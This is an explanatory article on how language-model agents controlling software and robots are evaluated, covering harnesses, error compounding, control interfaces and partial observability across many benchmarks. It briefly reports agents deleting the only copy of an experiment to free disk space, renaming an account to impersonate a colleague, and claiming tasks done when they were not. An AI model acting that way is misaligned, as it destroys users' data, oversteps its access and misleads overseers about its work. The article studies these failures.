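# Evaluating language models that act through tools and robots

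## What a test needs when the model acts

A language model is a neural network that continues text. For most of the technology's short history, people tested these models with a fixed list of questions and a program that compared the replies with a fixed list of answers. Many models now also run commands on computers, operate websites, write to company databases and steer robots. "Agent" usually means such a model together with the software that lets it act. Testing an agent differs from these earlier tests mainly because the agent's output changes its environment, and what the agent sees next depends on that change.

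To mark a model's answer to "At what temperature does ethanol boil at sea level?", an examiner needs only the correct answer, about 78 °C. Testing a model that controls a wheeled robot with an arm takes more. If the task is to bring the red mug from the kitchen, the tester needs a kitchen, real or simulated, with a mug in it. The robot needs a camera or some other sensor so the model can locate the mug, and the model needs a set of commands for moving the robot. The tester also needs a clock, because a mug that arrives after three hours is of little use, and because the robot keeps rolling while the model works out the next command. Before another attempt, somebody must put the mug back, charge the battery and clean up any spills. A judge must also decide whether the mug arrived, without relying on the model's report alone.

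Much the same applies when the model acts in software. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for engineers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end the conversation by saying the flight is booked, but the test result depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

### The loop

The fetch task runs as a loop. The robot's camera takes a picture. A program converts the picture into a form the model accepts and sends it with the request and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some text, such as an instruction to turn left by 30 degrees. The program extracts the instruction from the text, checks that the robot knows the command, and passes it to the motors. The wheels slip a little on the tiles, so the robot turns only 26 degrees. The camera takes another picture, which shows the edge of a doorway, and the model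 decides what to do next.

An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or the end of the budget. Other authors call it a "trial", "run" or "rollout". The *harness*, or scaffold, is the program between the model and its environment. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's actions and sets the budgets. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), the harness picks out each tool call (a request by the model to run some function), executes it, and appends the response to the text that the model reads next. A cap on the number of turns ends the episode if the model does not. In *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), the harness also fetches relevant notes from a memory before the model decides, and it validates the proposed action before carrying it out.

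A score measures the model and its scaffold together. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 923,158 results from 30 benchmarks, defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, because the same model can get substantially different results with another scaffold. It defines a task as an instruction paired with a starting state, so "bring the mug" is one task when the mug is on the counter and another when it is in a closed dishwasher.

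A *policy* is any rule or network that turns observations into actions. A language model inside its harness is a policy, and so is the small network that keeps a four-legged robot on its feet. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. One robot may use several policies. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models set motor forces themselves in some tests, and in others they sent steering commands to a ready-made walking policy or supervised a VLA. When a language model steers a walking policy, the walking policy runs in a fast loop inside the language model's slower one.

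The *checker* is the program, person or model that decides whether the agent did the task. The *trace* is the time-ordered record of the episode's observations, model output, actions, tool results, sensor data and video. A checker that looks only at the final result can miss much of what the trace contains. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, and the checker scored the episode as solved.

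### The formal description

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model with six parts. The standard account for artificial intelligence is *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which took the model from operations research. Its example is a robot in a large office building. The robot overshoots its turns and mistakes corridors for corners, and it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor.

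| Part | Meaning | The ethanol question | The mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | every way the world can be | the question, then the end | positions of robot, mug and doors; charge in the battery |
| Actions | what the agent can do | write one reply | drive, turn, reach, grip |
| Transition probabilities, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* | any reply ends the episode, with certainty | a turn of 30 degrees may come out as 26 |
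| Observations | what the agent can sense | the full text of the question | camera images, force readings |
| Observation probabilities, *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) | the chance of sensing *o* once action *a* has led to *s′* | certainty | a mug behind the kettle may not show |
| Reward, *R*(*s*, *a*) | the number the agent earns for action *a* in state *s* | 1 for the stored answer, otherwise 0 | 1 when the mug reaches the person, 0 until then |

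"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation *o* but never the state *s*, so it has to remember what it has seen and done and estimate which states are likely. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over the episode. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since nearly every action does both. Stopping to ask the way takes time, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end.

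The ethanol column shows how little of this an exam uses. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls the one-reply case a degenerate decision process. It has a single state, the prompt, and always ends after one step. For an agent, the quantity to maximise is the expected sum E[Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] over all steps *t* (leaving aside any discount for later rewards). For a single reply, this reduces to E[*r*(*a*)], the expected reward for that reply. The paper makes the comparison for training methods, but the same reduction applies to tests. The model sees the whole question, so there is no hidden state. The reply changes nothing that the next question depends on, so the examiner can ask a thousand questions in any order, or all at once, without restoring anything.

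Nobody can write out the transition probabilities of a kitchen or a live website. The methods in the 1998 paper need a list of every state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allows for worlds whose rules shift during a run and whose next state depends on more than the current one. For people who build tests, the POMDP is mostly useful as a checklist of parts that they must either specify or leave to chance.

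### How errors add up

A model that acts over a hundred steps has a hundred chances to go wrong, compared with one on an exam question. If a task needs *N* steps and the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets them all right with probability *p*ᴺ. At 99% per step, that is about 61% over 50 steps and 37% over 100. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability *s*, which is roughly ln *s* / ln *p*. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9%, which would hardly change an exam score, increases the length at which the agent succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

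The formula assumes that the chance of error is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions openly. Both are false for real agents, the second more obviously, since a robot that misses the handle of the mug can reach again. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect of recovery with a small model in which an agent is clean, contaminated by an error, or finally failed. A clean agent makes an error with probability 3% per step, and a contaminated one fails for good with probability 5% per step. The agent's chance of avoiding final failure for 100 steps is about 0.1 if it never recovers from contamination, and about 0.6 if it recovers with probability 25% per step. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on noticing and repairing errors.

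Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of software, computer-use and science tasks. Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they had made a mistake. How often they recovered depended on the task and on the feedback from the environment. Agents that repaired software often failed to notice their errors but still recovered, because the environment's feedback revealed them. Agents that operated computers noticed more of their errors but stayed stuck. Clear error messages in a test environment therefore raise an agent's score.

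The errors are also not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then gave them one word per turn and told them to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of those that answered without intermediate reasoning, Qwen3-32B (September 2025), fell below 50% within 15 turns. The experimenters then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and the more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on later turns. Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step that followed a wrong step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong as one that followed a correct step. Part of that ratio may be due to hard tasks, which produce many errors whatever the agent has just done.

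Agents often complete more long tasks than *p*ᴺ predicts, because errors cluster in some episodes and leave the others error-free. Suppose an agent averages 99% success per step across two equally common kinds of task. In one kind, every step succeeds, and in the other, each step succeeds 98% of the time. Over 100 steps, the agent completes all of the first kind and 13% of the second, or about 57% overall, while the formula predicts 37%.

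*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the success rate on a chain of subtasks equals the product of the success rates on the individual subtasks. It uses chains of up to 20 subtasks on simulated web services. Across 19 models, the success rate on 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (August 2026) passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a success rate of about 35% on 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7% of them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may come from the grading. The checker inspects only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depends on, so an agent can pass a chain without completing every subtask. Successful runs of 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 calls.

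Data from the evaluation organisation METR also count against a constant error rate. METR measures tasks by the time they take a skilled person, and the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that an agent's risk of failure per minute of that time stays the same. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that the risk fell during a task for every model. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant rate implies. This need not contradict the word-adding experiment, in which accuracy fell over successive turns, because METR's data mix many different tasks and the long ones that an agent completes may be those that suit it. Ord also warns about extrapolation, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates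 that differ by a factor of twenty for the longest task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, also reports results both above and below what the simple formula predicts. The formula is still a good baseline for comparison, but the success rate for whole episodes has to be measured by running them in full.

### Software agents and robots on one scale

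Hidden state, side effects and long episodes are problems for software agents as much as for robots. Wang and colleagues describe a run with all three. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was using the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It twice observed evidence of the mistake but didn't act on it. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the account still had the wrong name. The only two of the agent's 98 actions that changed anything outside it were the harmful ones, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person.

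Robots raise the same difficulties, some of them in a more severe form. A web page mostly waits for the next click, but a robot that loses its balance keeps falling. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot through its motors takes roughly 83 commands a second. The language models of July 2026 produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds when they answered without extended reasoning. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model computed, which is impossible with a real robot. A slow model is much less of a problem for an arm bolted to a table, which does not have to balance.

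Hardware also wears. Batteries fade, grippers loosen and a bad fall can bend a joint, so the robot's condition has changed slightly between the first episode and the fiftieth. A person usually has to reset the scene by hand, which limits how many episodes can be run. Wan and colleagues ran 44,362 trials on their simulated services, whereas Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, ran each of six tasks on a real wheeled robot five times per model.

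Tests of software agents are not always easier to reset than tests of robots. Testers can reset a simulated arm as easily as a test database, but when an agent writes to real customers, its messages can't be unsent, as Wang and colleagues point out. That agent is therefore closer to the robot in the kitchen than the simulated arm is.

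## How the model is connected to the body or the software

To lift a red mug with a robot arm, a model may move the hand a few centimetres at a time, or it may write "pick up the red mug" and leave the movement to a network trained for the purpose. The *control interface* is the set of commands the model may give. The more each command does, the less the model has to do, so a score measures the model, the harness and the control interface together. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a simulated arm, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11% of 100 tasks with basic movement commands and 77% of the same tasks with a good set of ready-made skills (September 2026).

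### Levels of control

Under *direct control*, the model chooses each low-level movement. On a legged robot, it sets a torque (turning force) for every joint. That means 12 torques at a time for the four-legged Unitree Go2 and 29 for the humanoid Unitree G1. Direct control of an arm is usually less demanding because the model specifies how the hand should move, and a conventional controller works out what the joints must do. *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses commands of seven numbers between −1 and 1. Three shift the hand by up to 5 cm along each axis, three rotate it by up to half a radian (about 29 degrees), and the last opens or closes the gripper. The model may send up to 50 of these commands in one batch before it receives feedback on their effects.

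The model can write a controller, a program that reads the sensors and sets the motors, instead of choosing each movement itself. The robot then does not wait for the model between movements, but the model has to write code in advance for whatever situations the program will encounter. For robot arms, the program is often a script that calls existing functions, such as one that finds a mug in a picture and one that moves the hand to a given point.

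Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, put Claude Opus 4.5 in an ordinary software-engineering harness and had it write such scripts for LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. It solved 84.9% of 120 tasks, but the simulator gave it the exact positions of the objects, and it could rewrite and rerun a script until it succeeded or gave up. With a limit of ten attempts per task, it solved 70.6%. Even with that limit, the test is easier than one that allows a single attempt, because the model can try again after each reset.

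The model can also train a small neural network, called a policy, to control the robot. It writes the reward function (the formula that scores the robot's behaviour during training), chooses the network's shape and starts a training run in a simulator. This involves more decisions than writing a controller, and it takes longer to find out whether they were right.

Finally, the model can steer a policy that somebody else has trained. For a walking robot, it sends a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn, and the policy places the feet. For an arm, it gives an instruction to a vision-language-action (VLA) model and may check the movements the VLA proposes. The model then only has to decide where to go and whether the policy is doing the right thing, because the policy keeps the body upright or closes the gripper.

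### The Embody experiments

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues used a test suite called Embody to compare these levels. They ran twelve models from five companies and used the same fixed prompt for every model on a given interface.

The simplest bodies were three simulated toys: a pendulum to balance, a one-legged hopper, and TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game the researchers invented so that no model could have seen it before. The others were a simulated Go2, G1, and Franka Panda arm, which has seven joints and a fixed base. The researchers also made a few informal runs with a physical Go2.

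Most combinations of a model and a setting got 35 trials. The arm tests got 200, five on each of 40 LIBERO tasks. A set of navigation tasks in which the models steered the Go2's walking policy got 100 per condition.

On the toys, nearly all models did better by writing a controller than by training a policy. The exception was GPT-5.4 in TwinFlipper, the only model to consistently train a competent policy there, though it did relatively poorly through the other interfaces. The newer Claude models beat the older ones mainly because they learned more from failed attempts. Their first attempts were not much better, so a test with a single attempt would not have shown most of the improvement.

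Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that kept the Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 wrote programs of similar quality but fell far behind when they had to set the motor forces directly. Under this direct control, Opus 4.6 could keep the Go2 balanced but could not make it stand up.

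The G1 humanoid was harder still. No model got it up from a collapsed position in any trial, even with four hours to train a policy for the task. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.7, the Claude models did improve at balancing a G1 that was already upright.

In direct control of the arm, the model issued commands to move the hand. After each movement, it received pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never the coordinates of an object. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview had the highest rate, which corresponds to 11 successes in 200 episodes. Newer models usually got further before they failed. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but it completed fewer tasks because it made more mistakes along the way.

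Berman and colleagues also average most of the tests into one score, which ranges from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. The average depends on how many of the tests use each interface, so the same models would score higher on a suite with more steering and less direct control.

### Supervising a trained policy

The researchers then gave the models a VLA called MolmoAct. At each step MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could pass it on, change it or replace it. On the 40 LIBERO tasks, every model succeeded far more often than under direct control but did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone.

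Much of this shortfall came from the models changing MolmoAct's proposals. Berman and colleagues counted a model as following a proposal only if it passed on all seven numbers unchanged. By this measure, the Claude models generally followed MolmoAct much more often than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 followed it most. MolmoAct is good at the LIBERO tasks, so a model that changes its proposals usually makes them worse. Mythos Preview was the best model at moving the arm directly, but it did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

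A model may follow the VLA because it judges the proposals to be good or because it tends to defer. To find out which, the researchers built three new tasks from LIBERO scenes. MolmoAct could not complete any of them alone, so a good supervisor should have intervened more. Each model got 36 trials. The older Claude models and GPT-5.4 kept following MolmoAct fairly closely, which suggests that they had been deferring without much judgement all along. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less. They had apparently noticed that the proposals were poor, but they could seldom correct them.

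MolmoAct alone scored zero on the new tasks. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, but this is weak evidence of skill because a single success is enough to beat zero. Only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the new tasks. Its tendency to overrule the VLA, which lowered its success on familiar tasks, may have helped it here. Running the same three tasks under direct control would show how much MolmoAct contributed to these successes.

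### What has changed since July 2026

Berman and colleagues concluded that the leading models of the time could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had newer models operate a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). Each model first had practice episodes, from which it kept only its own notes and code.

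Success in such a test refutes the July conclusion if the models balance the robot themselves or write programs that do. If a trained walking policy keeps the G1 upright instead, the models are only steering, and the conclusion stands. Judging the result therefore requires knowing what software runs between the model and the joints, as well as the success rate.

In either case, a language model that chooses every movement is still much too slow to balance a humanoid in real time. In *Embodied Skill Bench*, GPT-6 Astra averaged more than a minute per action when it used basic commands. Something faster has to do the balancing, though it could be a program the model writes rather than a pretrained policy.

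The July results for arms are out of date. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra used basic commands to solve 92% of a set of LIBERO tasks with changes to the wording, the objects, their positions or the goal. The interface gave the model somewhat more help than Embody's, because the model could ask for the depth at any point in the picture. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 11% with the same commands and harness, so the newer model accounts for most of the difference between the two scores.

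*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026), an early evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on robot tasks, said existing studies showed that direct control was feasible, but not that it could generally replace trained robot policies. By late November, language models held the top two places in an index of robot benchmarks maintained by the company Playground, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

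### The dispute over ready-made skills

Because the interface affects the score so much, test designers have to decide how much help it should give the model, and they disagree. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this help by having twelve models write programs for seven simulated arm tasks, with 100 trials per task in each setting. In the easiest setting, the models could call high-level functions written by people, and the simulator supplied exact object positions. In the hardest, they had only basic functions, such as finding an object in an image from a description or calculating joint angles, and no examples of how to use them. The average success rate fell at each step from the easiest setting to the hardest.

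In the hardest setting, none of the models (March 2026) matched the programs that seven of the researchers wrote with the same functions. Those programs succeeded 88.5% of the time. The comparison favours the researchers, who could debug their programs first, whereas the models had one try.

High-level functions mattered less when a model could see the result and try again. Gemini 3 Pro did better with basic functions, several turns and a written description of what had changed in the scene than with high-level functions in a single turn. Fu and colleagues include high-level functions in their benchmark but recommend judging general-purpose agents mainly on basic ones, arguing that high-level functions hide failures of low-level reasoning. High-level functions also prevent behaviour that their designers did not plan for, such as trying a second way of finding an object when the first one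 fails.

Fu and colleagues prefer skills that agents work out for themselves. They had Gemini 3 Pro pick out nine reusable functions from the models' successful programs. They gave an agent these functions, feedback on each turn and several candidate programs to choose from, and it matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The functions came from programs for the same seven tasks, which may have helped the agent.

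Robot developers already have many trained policies, perception tools and written procedures, but it is unclear how well agents can use them. *Embodied Skill Bench* packages this material as 250 skills, of which 133 are for acting, 20 are for perceiving, and 97 contain advice on planning, checking and recovery. Four agents attempted the same 100 tasks under two conditions, with either basic commands only or skills only.

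| Model (September 2026) | Basic commands only | Skills only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% |

The skills helped the three weaker models and reduced the amount of text they had to process by 58 to 85%, but lowered GPT-6 Astra's success by 31 percentage points. Models that were up to 81 points apart with basic commands scored within three points with skills, so the skills-only score mostly reflects the quality of the skills.

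GPT-5.6 Sol's score also depended on which set of skills it received, ranging from 36% to 77%. It scored 36% when a keyword search chose the skills, and for 20 of the tasks that search found no skill that could move the arm.

The skills have their own weaknesses. With the set of skills that let it solve 63% of tasks overall, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 92% of those with reworded instructions but only 36% of those in which objects had swapped places. Fu and colleagues found a similar weakness in π0.5, a well-known VLA, which succeeded at most 1% of the time when the instruction named a different object in the scene than the original task did.

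Diao and colleagues argue that benchmarks should not supply ready-made skills. If a benchmark selects what the agent sees, or turns one command into a whole manipulation, it does part of the agent's work, and the score no longer shows which abilities belong to the agent. Their benchmark fixes only the available observations, the basic commands and the limits on actions and time. The agent decides what to look at, how to divide the task and how to combine movements. GPT-6 Astra also came first on this benchmark, with 45.0 out of 100 (September 2026).

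The table's near-equal scores with skills support this argument. But even with this interface, a standard controller handles part of the control by turning the hand movements into joint movements. The models also ran in different harnesses, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's, so Diao and colleagues treat each agent as a pair of model and harness.

The main reason to supply skills is that real robots have them. Anyone who puts a language model in charge of a walking robot will probably use an existing walking policy, and the model's ability to judge when to trust that policy is worth testing. Skills also save time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 3.4 minutes per task with skills only and 20.5 minutes with basic commands.

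Some tests let the agent choose how to act. When GPT-6 Astra kept its basic commands and could use, change or ignore each skill, it solved 85% of the tasks and processed 14% less text than with basic commands alone. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) also gives the agent the robot's control interface and lets it decide how to produce its actions. Such tests are closer to how people would use a capable agent, but a low score may come from a poor choice of method as well as from poor control.

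Both sides have a point, because a test with basic commands measures what the agent can do by itself, while a test with skills measures what it can do with a particular set of equipment. *Embodied Skill Bench* runs the same tasks both ways, so it measures both abilities and the difference between them.

Whichever design testers choose, they need to report exactly what the agent could use. *Embodied Playground* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of access for this purpose. At the lowest level, the agent has camera images, readings from the robot's own sensors, and any code it writes itself. The second level adds tools for perception and motion planning, the third adds trained models that suggest how to grasp an object, and the fourth adds data from inside the simulator, such as exact object positions. The record of each run also lists the individual tools and their versions.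 None of the levels allows a pretrained policy that moves the robot, so the scale would need another level to describe a test like Embody's with MolmoAct.

### One model, two harnesses

The harness can change a software agent's score just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports the model's results in two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

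| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports the higher one. The two scores come from different effort settings, but this does not explain the gap, which is at least 35 points at every setting.

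The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. If it works out that a switch opens a door but does not write this down, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

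The harness also affects how much reasoning effort appears to help. GPT-6 Astra scored 45 points higher at maximum effort than at low effort in the Standard harness, but effort made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter harness.

ARC Prize defends both harnesses, for reasons much like those in the dispute over robot skills. The Standard harness gives models from all companies the same minimal interface, which makes them easier to compare. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both scores.

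### Consequences for risk assessment

A low score in a test with a minimal interface is weak evidence that a model is harmless. Berman and colleagues point out that a deployed robot would come with a competent controller, so testing the model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robotic system. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11% with basic commands but 77% when given a set of existing skills, so the lower score alone might wrongly reassure someone deciding whether to let it operate an arm.

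More equipment does not always raise the score. GPT-6 Astra did worse when it could use only skills, and MolmoAct did better without a supervisor. Testers who want to know how much harm a model could do therefore have to try several interfaces, including ones a user could build from freely available parts, and take the highest score.

A risk assessment can also go out of date even if the language model doesn't change. If somebody releases a better walking policy or VLA, a language model that can steer it may be able to do more in the physical world than it could during testing.

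## What the model can and cannot observe

A model with a good set of commands can still fail because it lacks information about where things are. A robot's camera shows one side of one room, and a phone screen shows a few lines of a long list. The model has to act on a *belief state*, the probability it should assign to each possible state of the world given its observations and actions so far.

### Updating a belief

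Suppose a cup is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the living room. A robot that looks in the right room finds the cup 80% of the time, and it never reports a cup that is not there. The robot looks in the kitchen and finds nothing. Either the cup is in the kitchen and the robot missed it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or the cup is in the living room, which has probability 0.5. The chance that the cup is in the kitchen is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%.

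Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, give the general rule. In the notation used earlier for the POMDP, an agent that takes action *a* and then observes *o* should give each state *s′* the probability

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*)

The sum predicts the state of the world after the action. The factor *O* then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. In the cup example nothing moves, so the sum leaves the probabilities unchanged. If there were a 10% chance that somebody carried the cup to the other room after the robot looked, the sum would raise the probability that the cup is in the kitchen from 17% to 23%.

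If nobody has moved the cup and the robot then finds nothing in the living room either, the probabilities return to 50% each, and the robot should go back to the kitchen. An agent that wrote "not in the kitchen" after its first look will not go back. A second empty look in the kitchen would have lowered the probability that the cup was there to about 4%, but only if the two looks were independent. If the cup is behind the kettle, looking again from the same spot adds no information, so the robot has to move.

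Language models normally keep a record of pictures and notes and reason from it in words, rather than calculating any of this. Their reasoning may or may not come close to the rule.

### Looking, recognising, remembering and noticing change

A text prompt usually contains the facts the model needs, but an agent has to look in the right place, recognise what is there, remember it, and notice when the world has changed. When an agent fails a household task, testers cannot tell from the failure alone which of these went wrong, so they build tasks that test one of these abilities and hold the others fixed.

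*MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify handwritten digits through a small window that covers about 8% of the picture. The model moves the window until it is ready to name the digit. To measure recognition alone, the researchers also showed the whole picture, and the ten models named 83 to 99% of single digits correctly. Through the window, the best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, named 75% correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 94% to 23% (September 2026, 100 episodes each). With two digits side by side, Gemini 3.7 Flash got 47% right and five models got none right.

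The path of the window shows whether an agent failed to look in the right places or failed to remember what it saw. On the two-digit pictures, agents that had seen no more than a quarter of one of the digits were right 1% of the time, but agents that had seen more than three quarters of both were right only 26% of the time. The researchers also pasted the glimpses an agent had collected into a single picture, each in its proper place, and asked the same model for an answer. Claude Opus 5 had scored 13% on two digits when working from its own written notes. It scored 67% with the assembled picture, which shows that it had mostly looked in the right places but could not combine what it saw.

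Some agents stopped too soon. Among 1,600 two-digit runs, 323 ended with a one-digit answer, and in 238 of those the agent had never seen any part of the other digit. These agents mistook blank space for the end of the picture and stopped after about 15 of their 78 steps. Other agents did not correct their mistakes. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept a wrong reading in its final answer in 15 of 17 runs in which it had carried one forward.

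A test of whether an agent can look for information also has to exclude tasks it could solve from its starting view. *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 35 simulated tasks for a humanoid that can turn its head and torso, with objects spread over a half-circle around it. The first view never shows the robot enough to decide what to do, but it can find the missing information by searching or handling objects. That information must remain relevant after it leaves the camera's view and must affect what the robot does next. To check the design, the researchers stopped one policy from controlling the viewpoint, and its success rate fell from 63% to 0.3%. They had trained their policies on demonstrations of these tasks, so the result is better evidence about the tasks than about general-purpose language models.

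Models can struggle with visual tasks even when they don't have to move a camera. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave models tasks that can't be solved from any single description of a picture, so the model has to keep going back to the picture itself. GPT-5.5, the best model, solved 10.6% of them (July 2026), while three people averaged 96.1%.

To isolate whether agents notice a change, Fang and Ke gave them the same task in a normal version and a secretly altered one. In one altered version, every command to a robot arm missed by the same distance in the same direction. In another, "left" moved a robot to the right. Using an existing planning method, Gemini 2.0 Flash always reached the arm's target in the normal version but only 6% of the time in the altered one. When the researchers had it test its assumptions before planning, it succeeded 80% of the time.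 GPT-4o succeeded only 22% of the time with the same change of method. Both models are long out of date, but the paired design is still useful because only the alteration can explain a consistent gap between the two versions.

### Finding the way with one camera

Navigation involves several of these demands at once. In the Embody experiments of July 2026, Berman and colleagues had models steer the simulated Go2's walking policy in eleven tasks. In ten of them, the model received pictures from a forward-facing camera.

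| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Find the X | Walk to a table 7.6 metres away marked with a blue X, starting in a random direction |
| Visual search | Find a red sphere hidden behind obstacles in a walled arena |
| Colour sequence | Visit coloured circles in a given order |
| Return home | Follow markers along a winding path, then walk back from memory after they vanish |
| Maze | Get through an unfamiliar maze without a map |
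| Invisible walls | Reach a visible goal although walls that the camera does not show block the direct path |
| Obstacle course | Pass through gaps of varying width, which requires knowing the robot's size |
| One-shot course | Plan every command for an L-shaped hallway from a map, with no camera |
| Drift detection | Patrol four points while a growing error corrupts the commands |
| Turn correction | Notice from the next picture that a turn fell short, and correct it |
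| Exploration report | Roam an arena, then answer questions about its layout from memory |

Mythos Preview had the highest average score, 54 out of 100. The models could complete simple navigation tasks but consistently failed when they had to keep track of their position for long or plan a whole route without feedback. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials on longer versions of the one-shot course, even after twenty practice runs.

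Opus 4.7 scored about the same overall as Opus 4.6. It did 24 points better at correcting turns and 11 points better at returning home, but its score with invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. The camera shows a clear path through an invisible wall, and the only evidence of the wall is that the robot has stopped advancing, so the model has to remember where it was blocked. If the researchers spread the 100 trials per condition evenly, each task had about nine, so differences on single tasks are uncertain.

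The researchers then gave the models extra help. A compass, which reported the robot's heading in degrees, raised the score of every configuration they tested. A crosshair in the middle of the picture and a coloured overlay showing depth made little difference, though the depth overlay slightly lowered the stronger models' scores. A camera behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

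On the arm tasks, too, depth maps and outlines of the objects had almost no effect. Performance improved when the model could move a cursor over the image from the gripper's camera and get the identity and distance of the object at that point. With the cursor, Mythos Preview succeeded in 16 of 50 trials (32%), up from 3 (6%). A depth map contains the same distances, but the model has to extract the one it needs from thousands. The compass and the cursor provide the needed information directly, though like ready-made skills, they do part of the agent's work.

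Berman and colleagues also replaced the pictures with descriptions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they had trouble recognizing what was in the pictures. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, so they were using information from the pictures that the descriptions left out.

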